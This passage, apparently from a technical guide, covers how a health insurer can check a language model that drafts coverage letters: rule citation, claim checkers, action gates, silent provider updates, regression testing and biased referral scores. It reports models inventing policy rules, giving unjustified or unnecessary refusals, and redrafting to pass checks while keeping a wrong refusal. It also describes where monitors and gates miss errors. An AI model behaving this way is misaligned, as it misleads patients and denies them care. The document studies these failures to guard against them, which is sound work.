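Torres and colleagues measured how often their systems made policy claims that had no basis in the policy documents. The rate was 14% for a language model without retrieval, 5% with retrieval and 2% with an extra layer of checks on the reasoning. They did not test the date filter separately, so the results don't show that it caused the fall from 14% to 5%. The alerts were synthetic, the researchers wrote the policy documents for the experiment, and they did not name the models. The order of the three results is believable, but an insurer should not use these percentages in its own forecast.

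### A clause for every stated rule

Retrieval supplies the right text but does not stop the model from adding to it. The insurer can require the model to return every rule it relies on as a separate entry with a clause identifier, and then build the letter from those entries. A program then checks that each identifier belongs to a retrieved passage.

The model may still state a rule in an ordinary sentence. Code can search the draft for periods of time, sums of money and phrases such as "must" or "only if", and hold the draft if any sentence containing one of these has no identifier. This crude search will flag some harmless sentences, but it would also catch "requests must arrive within fourteen days of surgery".

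If the model attaches PHY-4 to that sentence, however, the draft passes, because the identifier is real and the clause is in force. The program has established only that the citation points to an existing clause.

In the *Policy-as-Skill* experiment, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested thirteen methods on 600 tasks, 150 each of answering policy questions, checking compliance, classifying risk and detecting conflicts between policies. All the methods that used a language model used the same small one, a version of Gemma4. The policies were eleven short documents written for research, and a single expert labelled each task "not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review". The researchers had also studied errors on these tasks while developing the system, so they did not test it on new cases.

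Plain keyword search and the version with citation and record checks both had a citation precision of 1.000, meaning every citation referred to retrieved text. Keyword search made the right decision 28.5% of the time, and the version with checks did so 53.8% of the time. A program that answered "needs review" to every task would have been right on 272 of the 600, or 45.3%.

### Testing whether the clause supports the statement

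The next check compares the draft's statement with the clause it cites. In the simplest version, code searches the clause for every number, date and amount in the statement. "Fourteen days" is not in PHY-4, so the check stops the draft.

Torres and colleagues measured something close to this, the share of sentences whose names and figures all appeared in the evidence they cited. It was 54% without retrieval, 83% with retrieval and 88% with the extra checks.

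Checking that the figures match cannot detect a dropped exception. "The plan covers twelve sessions a year" agrees with the text of PHY-4 but is wrong for a patient with a knee replacement. To detect this kind of error, a person or a second model must check whether the statement follows from the clause.

How well a second model checks answers depends heavily on what it is given. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model judge 200 chatbot answers that people had already marked. The model found 26.1% of the wrong answers when given the company's full list of policies, and 69.6% when given a short statement of what each answer had to include and avoid. More than nine in ten of its flags were correct either way. This suggests giving the insurer's checker one statement at a time, with the cited clause and its exceptions but without the rest of the booklet.

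The insurer can also test whether a citation influenced the decision by removing the cited clause from the retrieved passages and running the request again. If the new draft refuses for the same reason, the clause probably had no effect. Torres and colleagues scored how well their system adjusted its reasoning after losing a key piece of evidence, and the extra checks raised the score from 0.57 to 0.76. Because each test needs another call to the model, the insurer might test only a sample of refusals.

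### Rule checks and their own errors

Rule checks can settle some conditions, such as a deadline or the number of sessions used, without a reader. Because these checks are consistent, it is tempting to let code overrule the model wherever possible.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested a controller, a program that examines the obligations and prohibitions in the retrieved text and can replace the model's decision. Adding it to the version with citation and record checks raised accuracy from 53.8% to 61.2%. It changed 401 of the 600 decisions: 181 from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong answer to another. The effect varied greatly by task.

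| Task | Accuracy without the controller | Accuracy with it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% | −8.7 |
| Compliance checks | 63.3% | 65.3% | +2.0 |
| Risk classification | 70.7% | 47.3% | −23.3 |
| Conflict detection | 40.7% | 100.0% | +59.3 |

The gain on conflict detection is a poor measure of the controller's judgement, because the right answer to all 150 of those tasks was "needs review". Accuracy on the other 450 tasks fell from 58.2% to 48.2%. The changes on policy questions and compliance checks are small enough to be chance, but the loss on risk classification is not. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that such a controller should act only where a rule is explicit, as with a clear prohibition or a missing mandatory document. At the insurer, code could check whether a patient has used twelve sessions, but a reviewer would still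 decide whether a thirteenth is medically necessary.

Writing the code by hand is slow, and a language model can do some of it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a "decision gate" that checks an AI agent's action before it takes effect. The researchers tested it on simulated customer service, including an airline's bookings and cancellations. For each kind of action, a language model first turns the written policy into a set of yes-or-no questions, a formula that combines the answers, and code to check anything the records can settle, such as dates, amounts and counts. The formula is needed because some rules can be met in more than one way. The airline, for example, allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds, but a plain list of requirements would demand all four. When the agent proposes an action, the code runs on the records and a second model uses the conversation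 to answer the questions.

The first version of the code raised false alarms on 11.3% of correct actions. The researchers ran it on logged actions and showed the language model up to sixteen of the flagged actions, without saying which flags were wrong. The model compared each one with the policy and the records and fixed the bugs it found. One bug treated the error message "User not found" as a customer's record. After this one round of repair, the false alarm rate fell to 1.4% on airline tasks not used in the repair. At the insurer, the same rates would mean about 134 false alarms a day before the repair and 17 after it. A repair can also lower false alarms by removing a correct check, so the insurer should rerun the code on known violations after each repair.

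In a single run of 50 airline tasks, an agent using GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50% without the gate, 68% with the code alone, 57% with the questions alone and 72% with both. Most of the gain seems to have come from the code. With the gate, the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six models and fell for the other two.

Two of JevAct's settings would be wrong for an insurer. After two revisions, JevAct lets the agent's next proposal go ahead without another check, and if the code crashes, it treats the action as compliant. These settings keep an agent from getting stuck, but the insurer should send the draft to a reviewer in both cases. The insurer should also limit redrafting, since repeated attempts may produce wording that passes the check but keeps the unjustified refusal.

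The gate also cannot catch every wrong action. Of 101 wrong actions in one labelled set, 42 failed none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy and the mistakes concerned what the customer had asked for. An insurer's rule checks could likewise pass an approval that follows every rule but is for the wrong treatment.

Errors in the code are more serious than a model's occasional error. If a programmer counts sessions from the start of the policy year when PHY-4 specifies the calendar year, the check will wrongly refuse every patient who exceeds the limit only under the wrong count, and the insurer will in effect be enforcing a rule that does not exist. Each check therefore needs a version, a link to the clause it implements, and test cases just inside and just outside every limit. The clause's owner should approve the test cases.

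### When the system finds no rule

If no clause passes these tests, the model should return "no rule found", and the insurer's software should stop the letter. The instructions have to include this as a normal answer, because a model that must choose between approval and refusal will choose one and supply a reason.

An empty search result can mean that the policy has no relevant rule or that the search missed it. The model can't reliably distinguish the two, so the request for the knee brace goes to the owner of the equipment rules. If the rule exists, the owner fixes the search. If it doesn't, the owner decides how the contract's general terms apply and, if similar requests are likely, has a new rule written and dated.

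The insurer can be stricter about refusals than approvals. An employer health plan in the United States must already name the provision behind a refusal, so blocking every refusal that lacks a supporting clause enforces an existing duty. A wrong approval costs the insurer money but does not deprive a patient of care, so checking a sample of approvals may be enough to control these errors.

A system can easily escalate too many cases to a person, and some measures hide this. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.854 for how well the version with citation and record checks chose which cases needed a person. F1 combines the share of necessary reviews that a system finds with the share of its referrals that are necessary, and a perfect score is 1. But 453 of the 600 tasks needed review, so a system that sent all 600 to a person would score 0.860. The insurer should compare its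 own escalation rule with sending every case to a person before judging the rule good.

### When several rules apply at once

A system can handle each rule correctly in isolation but fail when one request involves two. Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. Errors were about three times as common in those cases as in the others.

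In a controlled test, researchers generated 30 fictional companies with a total of 882 policy rules and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. In one example, a chatbot may describe products but may not give personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes asks which lunch to choose. The right answer describes the options without giving medical advice. Overall, the nine models tested made errors on 33.1% of the requests. The researchers also tested five of the models on each rule separately. Those models' error rates ranged from 2.4% to 4.2% on separate rules, compared with 15.9% to 49.3% when the rules were combined.

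Rules that require something to happen first were the hardest for seven of the nine models. The insurer has many such rules, such as a clause that allows extra sessions only once a surgeon's report has arrived. The model may grant the sessions too early or refuse them outright when it should request the report.

Liu and colleagues designed the requests to provoke failures, so the 33.1% error rate does not estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use. Two models made errors on 4% to 11% of requests written with simpler methods, compared with 32% of those written with the full method. The errors include unnecessary refusals and disclosures as well as false statements about policy. The automatic judge missed 30.4% of the errors that people found in the audited sample, so the true rate on these requests is probably higher than 33.1%.

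An insurer that tests one clause at a time would therefore get good results that do not carry over to its real cases. Its regression set should include requests to which more than one rule applies, such as one for a patient on their thirteenth session, seven months after knee surgery, whose plan changed in January. The clause owners can write the correct answers in advance and list the statements that the letter must not include.

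### What a checker does to 1,200 drafts a day

Suppose 1% of the insurer's 1,200 daily drafts still contain an invented rule after the work on the store and the search. That is 12 drafts a day. A checker catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,188.

- Correct flags: 0.90 × 12 = 10.8
- False flags: 0.05 × 1,188 = 59.4
- Missed drafts: 0.10 × 12 = 1.2

The checker raises about 70 flags a day, of which about 11 are right, and misses about one bad draft. More than five flags in six are false, although the checker is right about 95% of the drafts it sees. This happens because good drafts outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. In general, if *p* is the share of bad drafts, *c* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of good drafts that it wrongly flags, then

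share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The 90% and 5% are fairly generous assumptions. The table applies the error rates of two published checkers to the same 1,200 drafts. One is the judge that Liu and colleagues gave a separate standard for each answer. The other is the model that answers JevAct's questions, tested without the code on the 260 labelled airline actions in *Think Before You Act*.

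| Checker | Catches | Wrongly flags | Flags a day | Right | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed for the insurer | 90% | 5% | 70 | 11 | 1 |
| Judge with a standard for each answer | 70% | 4.7% | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| JevAct's model without the code | 32% | 1.3% | 19 | 4 | 8 |

Both were built for other work, and an insurer's checker might do better or worse, but they show the trade-off. JevAct's model flags drafts only at very high confidence, which keeps the list short but lets two-thirds of the bad drafts through.

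With the assumed checker, reducing false flags helps the insurer more than catching a few more bad drafts. Halving the false-flag rate to 2.5% removes about 30 flags a day. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% finds roughly one more bad draft every two days, which may still be worthwhile if the missed letters are refusals. If better retrieval halves the number of bad drafts to six a day, the checker still raises about 65 flags, of which only five are right. Fewer patients get a wrong letter, but the seven or so flags that each reviewer receives a day become easier to dismiss, and reviewers already have little time for them.

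The insurer has to measure these rates on its own drafts. False flags are easy to count because a reviewer looks at each one. Bad drafts that the checker misses are hard to find by sampling, since only about one unflagged draft in 940 would be bad. A random sample of 200 would contain none about four times in five. It is quicker to write a few hundred drafts that deliberately include invented rules, covering all five ways they arise, and count how many the checker catches. The result holds only for the model version the insurer tested, because a new version may invent different rules or word them in ways the checker does not recognise.

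## Detecting and approving changes to the model

The insurer does not control most of the parts of its system that could change. Its software kept working after the provider changed the model on Monday night, because requests to the same model name still returned well-formed replies.

### What can change under the same name

A hosted model is a stack of parts, and a change to any of them can alter a draft.

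| Part | Who can change it | What might happen to the insurer's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Provider | The model proposes refusals more readily |
| Numerical precision (how finely the computers store and calculate those numbers) | Provider or host | Small differences in wording, and now and then a different outcome |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before every request) | Provider or insurer | Shorter reasons that leave out exceptions |
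| Safety filter | Provider or host | An empty draft for a request that mentions an overdose |
| Routing (the choice of server or model for each request) | Provider | A few bad drafts among many good ones |
| Serving software | Provider or host | Stray characters or missing words |
| Retrieval index | Insurer | A different clause comes first, though no booklet has changed |
| Drafting instructions and thresholds | Insurer | More flags from the checker, or fewer |

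In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) also include tool access, computing budgets and tokenizers (programs that split text into the fragments, or tokens, a model processes) among the things that can change. They argue that current governance frameworks focus mainly on a model's weights, although many changes happen in the parts around them.

The insurer itself is responsible for the last two rows of the table. An employee who adds "be brief" to the drafting instructions can change more letters than a new model would. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend keeping every version of a prompt and retesting the prompts whenever the model changes.

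### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

The best-documented case, described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), involved three faults in the systems that serve the company's Claude models, not a new model.

On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Software changes on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

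The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Parts of the calculation ran at different levels of precision and could rank different tokens as most likely, so the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been masking a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next.

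Anthropic tests its models on benchmarks and releases changes to small groups first, but these measures did not catch the faults. Anthropic says this was because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, and users' reports contradicted each other because the faults had different symptoms on different platforms. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September. It published its technical account on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

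Anthropic did not intend any of this and denies ever lowering quality because of demand. For customers, though, the model's behaviour still changed without disclosure while its name stayed the same. A fault in 0.8% of requests would affect about ten of the insurer's 1,200 daily drafts. A nightly test of 500 cases would send about four requests to the wrong servers on average, and some of those would probably still get correct answers.

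A 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou is good evidence that two versions of one product can behave very differently within three months. It reported that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. People often cite this result as proof of silent updates, and *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) says the fall happened "without any version change". But according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), Chen and colleagues compared explicitly different versions, so their result does not show that a fixed version changed.

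### What a snapshot identifier fixes

The insurer could have prevented the Monday change by calling a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model, instead of a general name, which the provider can switch to a new version. Abraham and Bucknall use release notes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to show that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases over nineteen months.

The Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API, the interface that a customer's software calls.

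| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
| A central public map from general names to current snapshots | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to link an API response to the evaluation of the version served | 0 |

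The zero in the last row matters most to a deployer that relies on a provider's published tests. An API reply may contain a dated model identifier, but the identifier is the provider's own claim. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and filter behind the reply match those evaluated. Anthropic came closest because it documents fixed identifiers and reports that it evaluated the released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures for that model are the highest values across several internal versions.

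One person scored all the providers from public documents and ordinary API access. The co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the providers independently. The zeros are probably more reliable than the five and the two, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each zero, whereas the middle counts depend more on how strictly a reader interprets a provider's documentation. A zero means only that the public evidence is missing, and a large customer may have better terms in a private contract.

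A snapshot identifier normally fixes the weights, but the precision, filter, routing and serving software may still change, so pinning the snapshot would not have protected a customer from Anthropic's three faults. The same snapshot can also behave differently on different hosts, the companies that run other firms' models. For example, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Of the seven hosts in the scorecard, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision of each model it serves.

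Better identifiers are feasible. Replicate, another host, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from the deployed files that changes if the files do. Customers can keep using old versions by specifying their hashes. A hash would not reveal a fault in routing or in the hardware's own software.

The insurer should therefore ask for contract terms that list which parts stay fixed under the identifier and how much notice it gets before any of them changes. It should also get written permission to test, because six of the nine providers' terms forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use broadly enough to discourage it. An insurer checking its own drafts is not really competing with the provider, but it is better to settle this before a dispute.

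Pinning also only postpones the change, because providers retire old snapshots. Retirement dates can differ by host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. The insurer needs the date for the host it uses. If testing and approval take eight weeks, it has to start at least that long before the date, and preferably earlier in case the first candidate fails. If the insurer waits for each retirement, it may jump several versions at once and find it harder to trace what went wrong.

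### From an inventory to written requirements

The insurer first lists everything in the table of parts that it can see or set: the model identifier and host, the drafting instructions, the search settings, the date of the index, the version of the rule checks and every threshold. It gives this configuration a number, assigns a new number after any edit, and logs the current number with each decision. Where possible, the insurer changes one part at a time. If it replaces the model and rewrites the instructions in the same week, it will not know which change caused a rise in refusals.

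It then writes down what a new configuration has to achieve, before anyone sees any results. Chishti and colleagues propose the term "production contract" for such requirements. They test each group of risks separately, and a "compatibility gate" holds back an update that breaches any threshold until someone reviews it. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must be correctly formatted, and the code must contain no security violations.

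The grouping is needed because an average counts every error equally, so an unjustified refusal after knee surgery and a clumsy sentence in an approval would each be one error in 500. In *RADE*, a conceptual paper on deploying language models, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) separate failures that can defensibly be given a price from severe ones that cannot. They set a maximum probability for each severe failure, and a system must stay within those limits before anyone compares its costs and benefits with those of another system.

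The insurer's regression set of 500 cases might look like this.

| Risk group | Cases | Requirement | Old version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified and unjustified refusals | 150 | Right outcome in 90%, and no invented rule in any run | 140 |
| Exceptions and combined rules | 100 | Right outcome in 75% | 80 |
| Missing evidence | 80 | Asks for the missing document in 85% | 70 |
| Ordinary approvals | 120 | Right outcome in 95% | 118 |
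| Poor scans and incomplete forms | 50 | Usable draft, or handover to a person, in 80% | 42 |

Some of these thresholds look low because the set is full of hard cases and a reviewer still sees every draft. An insurer that wanted to remove its reviewers would need much stricter thresholds.

Nobody has yet shown how to set such thresholds well. *Test Before You Deploy* includes only an exploratory trial, with 25 programming prompts in three groups. Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models and judged much of the output by hand. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable from model to model, while tasks with structured output varied more, a difference that a single average would have hidden. One function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. The researchers suggest that an unannounced infrastructure change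 was the cause, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure. They could not tell which it was because they used Claude's web interface, which shows no fixed version identifier. They leave open how to calibrate the thresholds and how many runs are enough.

If the model invents a deadline in one run out of ten on a certain request, a single run misses the problem 90% of the time. Five runs have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of catching it, and twenty runs have an 88% chance. The insurer might therefore run all the cases five times and the refusals twenty times. For ordinary requirements, a case can count as right if most runs meet them. For a requirement of "no invented rule", one bad run has to count as a failure, since each live request gets only one draft.

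Testing cannot prove that a model will never break a rule. If 3,000 independent drafts contain no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as one in a thousand at the 95% confidence level. Running the same 150 cases twenty times also produces 3,000 drafts, but it gives weaker evidence than 3,000 different requests would.

### Eighteen new errors in 500 cases

The provider announces that it will retire the insurer's snapshot, and the insurer tests the successor. The insurer takes the majority verdict on each case and gets these results.

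| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 432 | 18 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 42 |

Accuracy falls from 90% (450 of 500 cases) to 88% (440). To judge whether this fall could be chance, the insurer can use McNemar's test, which is designed for comparing two methods on the same cases. The test uses only the 26 cases that one version got right and the other got wrong, because the other 474 don't help to choose between the versions. If neither version were better, each would be equally likely to be the correct one in any of the 26 cases, as with 26 tosses of a fair coin.

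The exact *p*-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction:

p = 2 × Σ C(26, k) × (1/2)²⁶, summed over k from 18 to 26, ≈ 0.076

Here C(26, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 26 cases got worse. Two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven about once in thirteen comparisons. By the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, the insurer has not shown that the new version is worse.

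Approving the new version on that basis would be a mistake. The test assesses whether the balance of gains and losses could be due to chance. A non-significant result does not establish that the versions are equally good, and with only 26 changed cases the test has limited power to detect a real difference. If the insurer doubled the set and got the same proportions, 36 against 16, *p* would drop below 0.01 even though the new version was no worse than before.

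The test also gives equal weight to a case the new version fixes and a case it breaks. Eight patients who now get the right answer do not compensate the eighteen who lost it, so somebody has to read all eighteen drafts. If the new version had fixed 30 cases and broken ten, the improvement would be statistically significant, but somebody would still have to read the ten drafts that were newly wrong.

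Suppose nine of the eighteen are in the group for exceptions and combined rules, where no case improved. The new version gets 71 of the group's 100 cases right and fails the 75% requirement. For this group alone, McNemar's *p* is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. Because the insurer looked at five groups, one could look bad by chance, but multiplying *p* by five as a rough correction still gives only about 0.02.

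The insurer also runs the old version twice to see how many cases flip when nothing has changed. If seven cases get worse and seven get better between those two runs, some of the eighteen are probably noise as well. Running each affected case several times on both versions, as with the physiotherapy letter, will usually show which are noise.

In this example, the nine drafts all grant extra sessions before the surgeon's report has arrived. A clearer instruction might correct that, but it could also break other cases, so the insurer would have to run the full 500 again. Each round of repair also fits the instructions more closely to these particular requests, so perhaps a hundred additional cases are worth holding back until the final test.

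### Live cases, approval and rollback

A regression set contains only problems that somebody thought of. The next test, known as shadow deployment, runs the new version on live requests without affecting how they are handled. For five days, the insurer's software sends each request to both versions, and reviewers see only the old version's draft. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment among the forms of evidence that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for medical devices.

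Live requests come without a known right answer, so a person has to settle disagreements between the versions. If they propose different outcomes in 3% of cases, that makes 36 a day, or three hours of work at five minutes each. The ten reviewers have no spare time, so senior staff outside the normal queue would have to do it. This comparison also can't reveal errors that both versions make, which is one reason to read a few drafts on which they agree.

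Nobody works with the new drafts during such a trial, so it cannot show how reviewers would respond to them. Reviewers might trust the drafts more because they read better, or spend longer looking for the clause. A limited release tests this. The insurer gives the new version a random 5% of requests, 60 a day, and compares refusals, corrections and review times with those for the rest. It decides in advance what would stop the release, such as a single invented rule in a letter that reached a patient. Anthropic's small-group releases did not reveal the August faults, which suggests treating a limited release mainly as a way to limit damage.

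A named person then approves the configuration, rejects it, or approves it only for certain kinds of request. This person should be accountable for the decisions and should not have built the system. The approval records the results for each group, what the reader of the eighteen drafts concluded, and any weakness the insurer has decided to accept. Even a large bank would have to write its own approval criteria, because SR 26-2 excludes generative models.

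The insurer also keeps the last approved configuration so that it can roll back to it. It has to restore all the parts together, since instructions tuned for the new model may work badly with the old one. Rehearsing the rollback before each release would show whether it works. Once the provider retires the old snapshot, the insurer can no longer roll back and has to use another approved model or manual processing.

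A customer also cannot roll back the provider's servers. During Anthropic's faults, customers could only wait, stop using the model or move to another host. Moving might have helped, because the peak share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests was 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, compared with 16% on Anthropic's own service, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. But a second host may have its own filter and numerical precision, so it counts as a separate configuration and needs its own tests before an emergency.

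### Detecting a change from token probabilities

All of this works for changes the insurer knows about. The insurer needs some kind of alarm to detect the others, and running 500 long requests every hour would be expensive.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts these values slightly, even on a request unrelated to the purpose of the change. The researchers therefore send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms.

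The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in varying batches and on different hardware. A simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms. Instead, the researchers compare a sample of replies from one period with a sample from another. For each of the *m* tokens that appear, they average the log probability in each sample, and then average the absolute differences:

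S = (1/m) × Σ |ā₁ᵢ − ā₂ᵢ|

Here ā₁ᵢ and ā₂ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the earlier and later samples. To find out whether S is unusually large, they use a permutation test. They pool the replies, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate S, many times over. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the original. If it is very small, the two samples probably came from different systems.

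The researchers tried the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
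| Comparing the text of the answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In many of the tests, the probabilities revealed a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints, each a model served by a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers name four providers that were asked about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a high threshold for flagging a change, so false alarms may be few, but they may have missed smaller changes.

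Many deployers can't use the method because their endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method harder to use. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each probe more expensive, although its own API still allowed single-token outputs.

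An alarm of this kind also doesn't identify the cause of a change or show whether it matters. A new graphics chip or a change in how the model handles refusals could set it off. It can miss a separate safety filter that acts after the model has written its answer, and it is poor at finding rare faults. With one probe an hour, a routing error in 0.8% of requests would affect about one probe every five days.

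If the probabilities are available, the insurer could use them to decide when to run its regression set. After an alarm, it runs all 500 cases and might hold back refusals for closer reading until it has the results. If the probabilities are not available, it can run a smaller selection of cases every night and monitor the daily refusal rate and the reasons given in live drafts. This is slower and less sensitive, but it tests the insurer's own index and instructions, which sending a lone "x" to the model would not do.

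### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem, except that a regulator, not an insurer, approves the changes. A significant change to a device can require a new application to the FDA, which is a burden when the maker wants to improve its software every few months. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without applying again for each one.

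The FDA issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024 and published the current version in August 2025. The current version covers devices with AI functions in all three main routes to the US market. A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them. The third assesses their benefits and risks and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

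Jha notes in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that plans are only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and that changes outside an authorised plan still go to the FDA for review. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) add in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers labelling and quality systems. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law.

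A program that drafts coverage decisions is probably not a medical device, so the insurer would be adopting the idea voluntarily. Its plan might let the claims director approve a newer snapshot from the same provider, or reworded instructions, once the candidate has met every requirement and someone has read all the new errors. Removing the reviewers, or extending the system to cancer treatment, would be outside the plan and go to the board. The main advantage is that the insurer sets the tests before a model's retirement date puts it under pressure to accept whatever the provider offers.

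Such a plan works only if the maker knows about a change before it happens. A device built on another company's language model may change when that company updates the model, and the maker cannot plan for an update that was never announced. The FDA addressed this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that makers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The discussion paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the FDA invited comments on it until 19 October 2026.

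Abraham and Bucknall propose putting more of the duty on the provider. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt, filter or routing would require disclosure within a fixed period. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they acknowledge that a provider could keep its results steady on the reference tests while behaviour changed elsewhere. No such duty exists yet, so the insurer has to find most of these changes itself.

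## Finding and correcting biased referrals

A referral score can stay the same for years and still treat one group worse than another. The insurer would not discover this by comparing each new version of its care-programme score with the old one, because both versions could pass over the same patients. Those patients get no letter to appeal against, so the insurer has to look for them.

### How a score comes to favour one group

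Bias in referrals depends heavily on the target, the quantity a model learns to predict. The insurer wants to find patients who need a nurse's help, but its database doesn't record need. It does record claims costs, so suppose the insurer trained the score to predict next year's costs instead. Patients who get less treatment than equally ill people cost less, so the score would rank them lower.

Poor data can also bias referrals. A patient who joined in October has three months of claims, and someone who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes that nobody has coded. When a record contains little information, a statistical model usually predicts something close to the average, so few of these patients reach a high cut-off even if they are as ill as everyone else. A cut-off that works well for people with long records can miss most of the patients who need care in a group with short records.

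A language model would add another risk if the insurer used it to read doctors' letters and suggest patients for the programme. A phrase such as "lives in a hostel" could change the suggestion even if the clinical facts stayed the same.

The insurer would miss most of this in its own results, because its nurses assess only the patients whom the score selects. Nobody finds out how many of the others needed help. If the insurer retrains the score on the nurses' findings, the new version learns only from patients the old version selected.

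### Health costs in place of health needs

The classic case involves almost the same kind of score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care programmes. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

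The researchers had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and to the patients' later health records. Their main sample came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their own doctor to consider enrolling them.

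The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

To measure bias, the researchers compared patients who had the same score. If the score reflects need equally well in both groups, Black and White patients with the same score *R* should have the same average health *H*:

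E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Here E is the average. The main measure of *H* was the number of active chronic conditions in the health record. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients.

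When the researchers repeated the comparison with costs, the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs, its target, equally well for both groups would have passed it.

Both results hold because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several likely reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors, but they could not separate the effects of these with their data.

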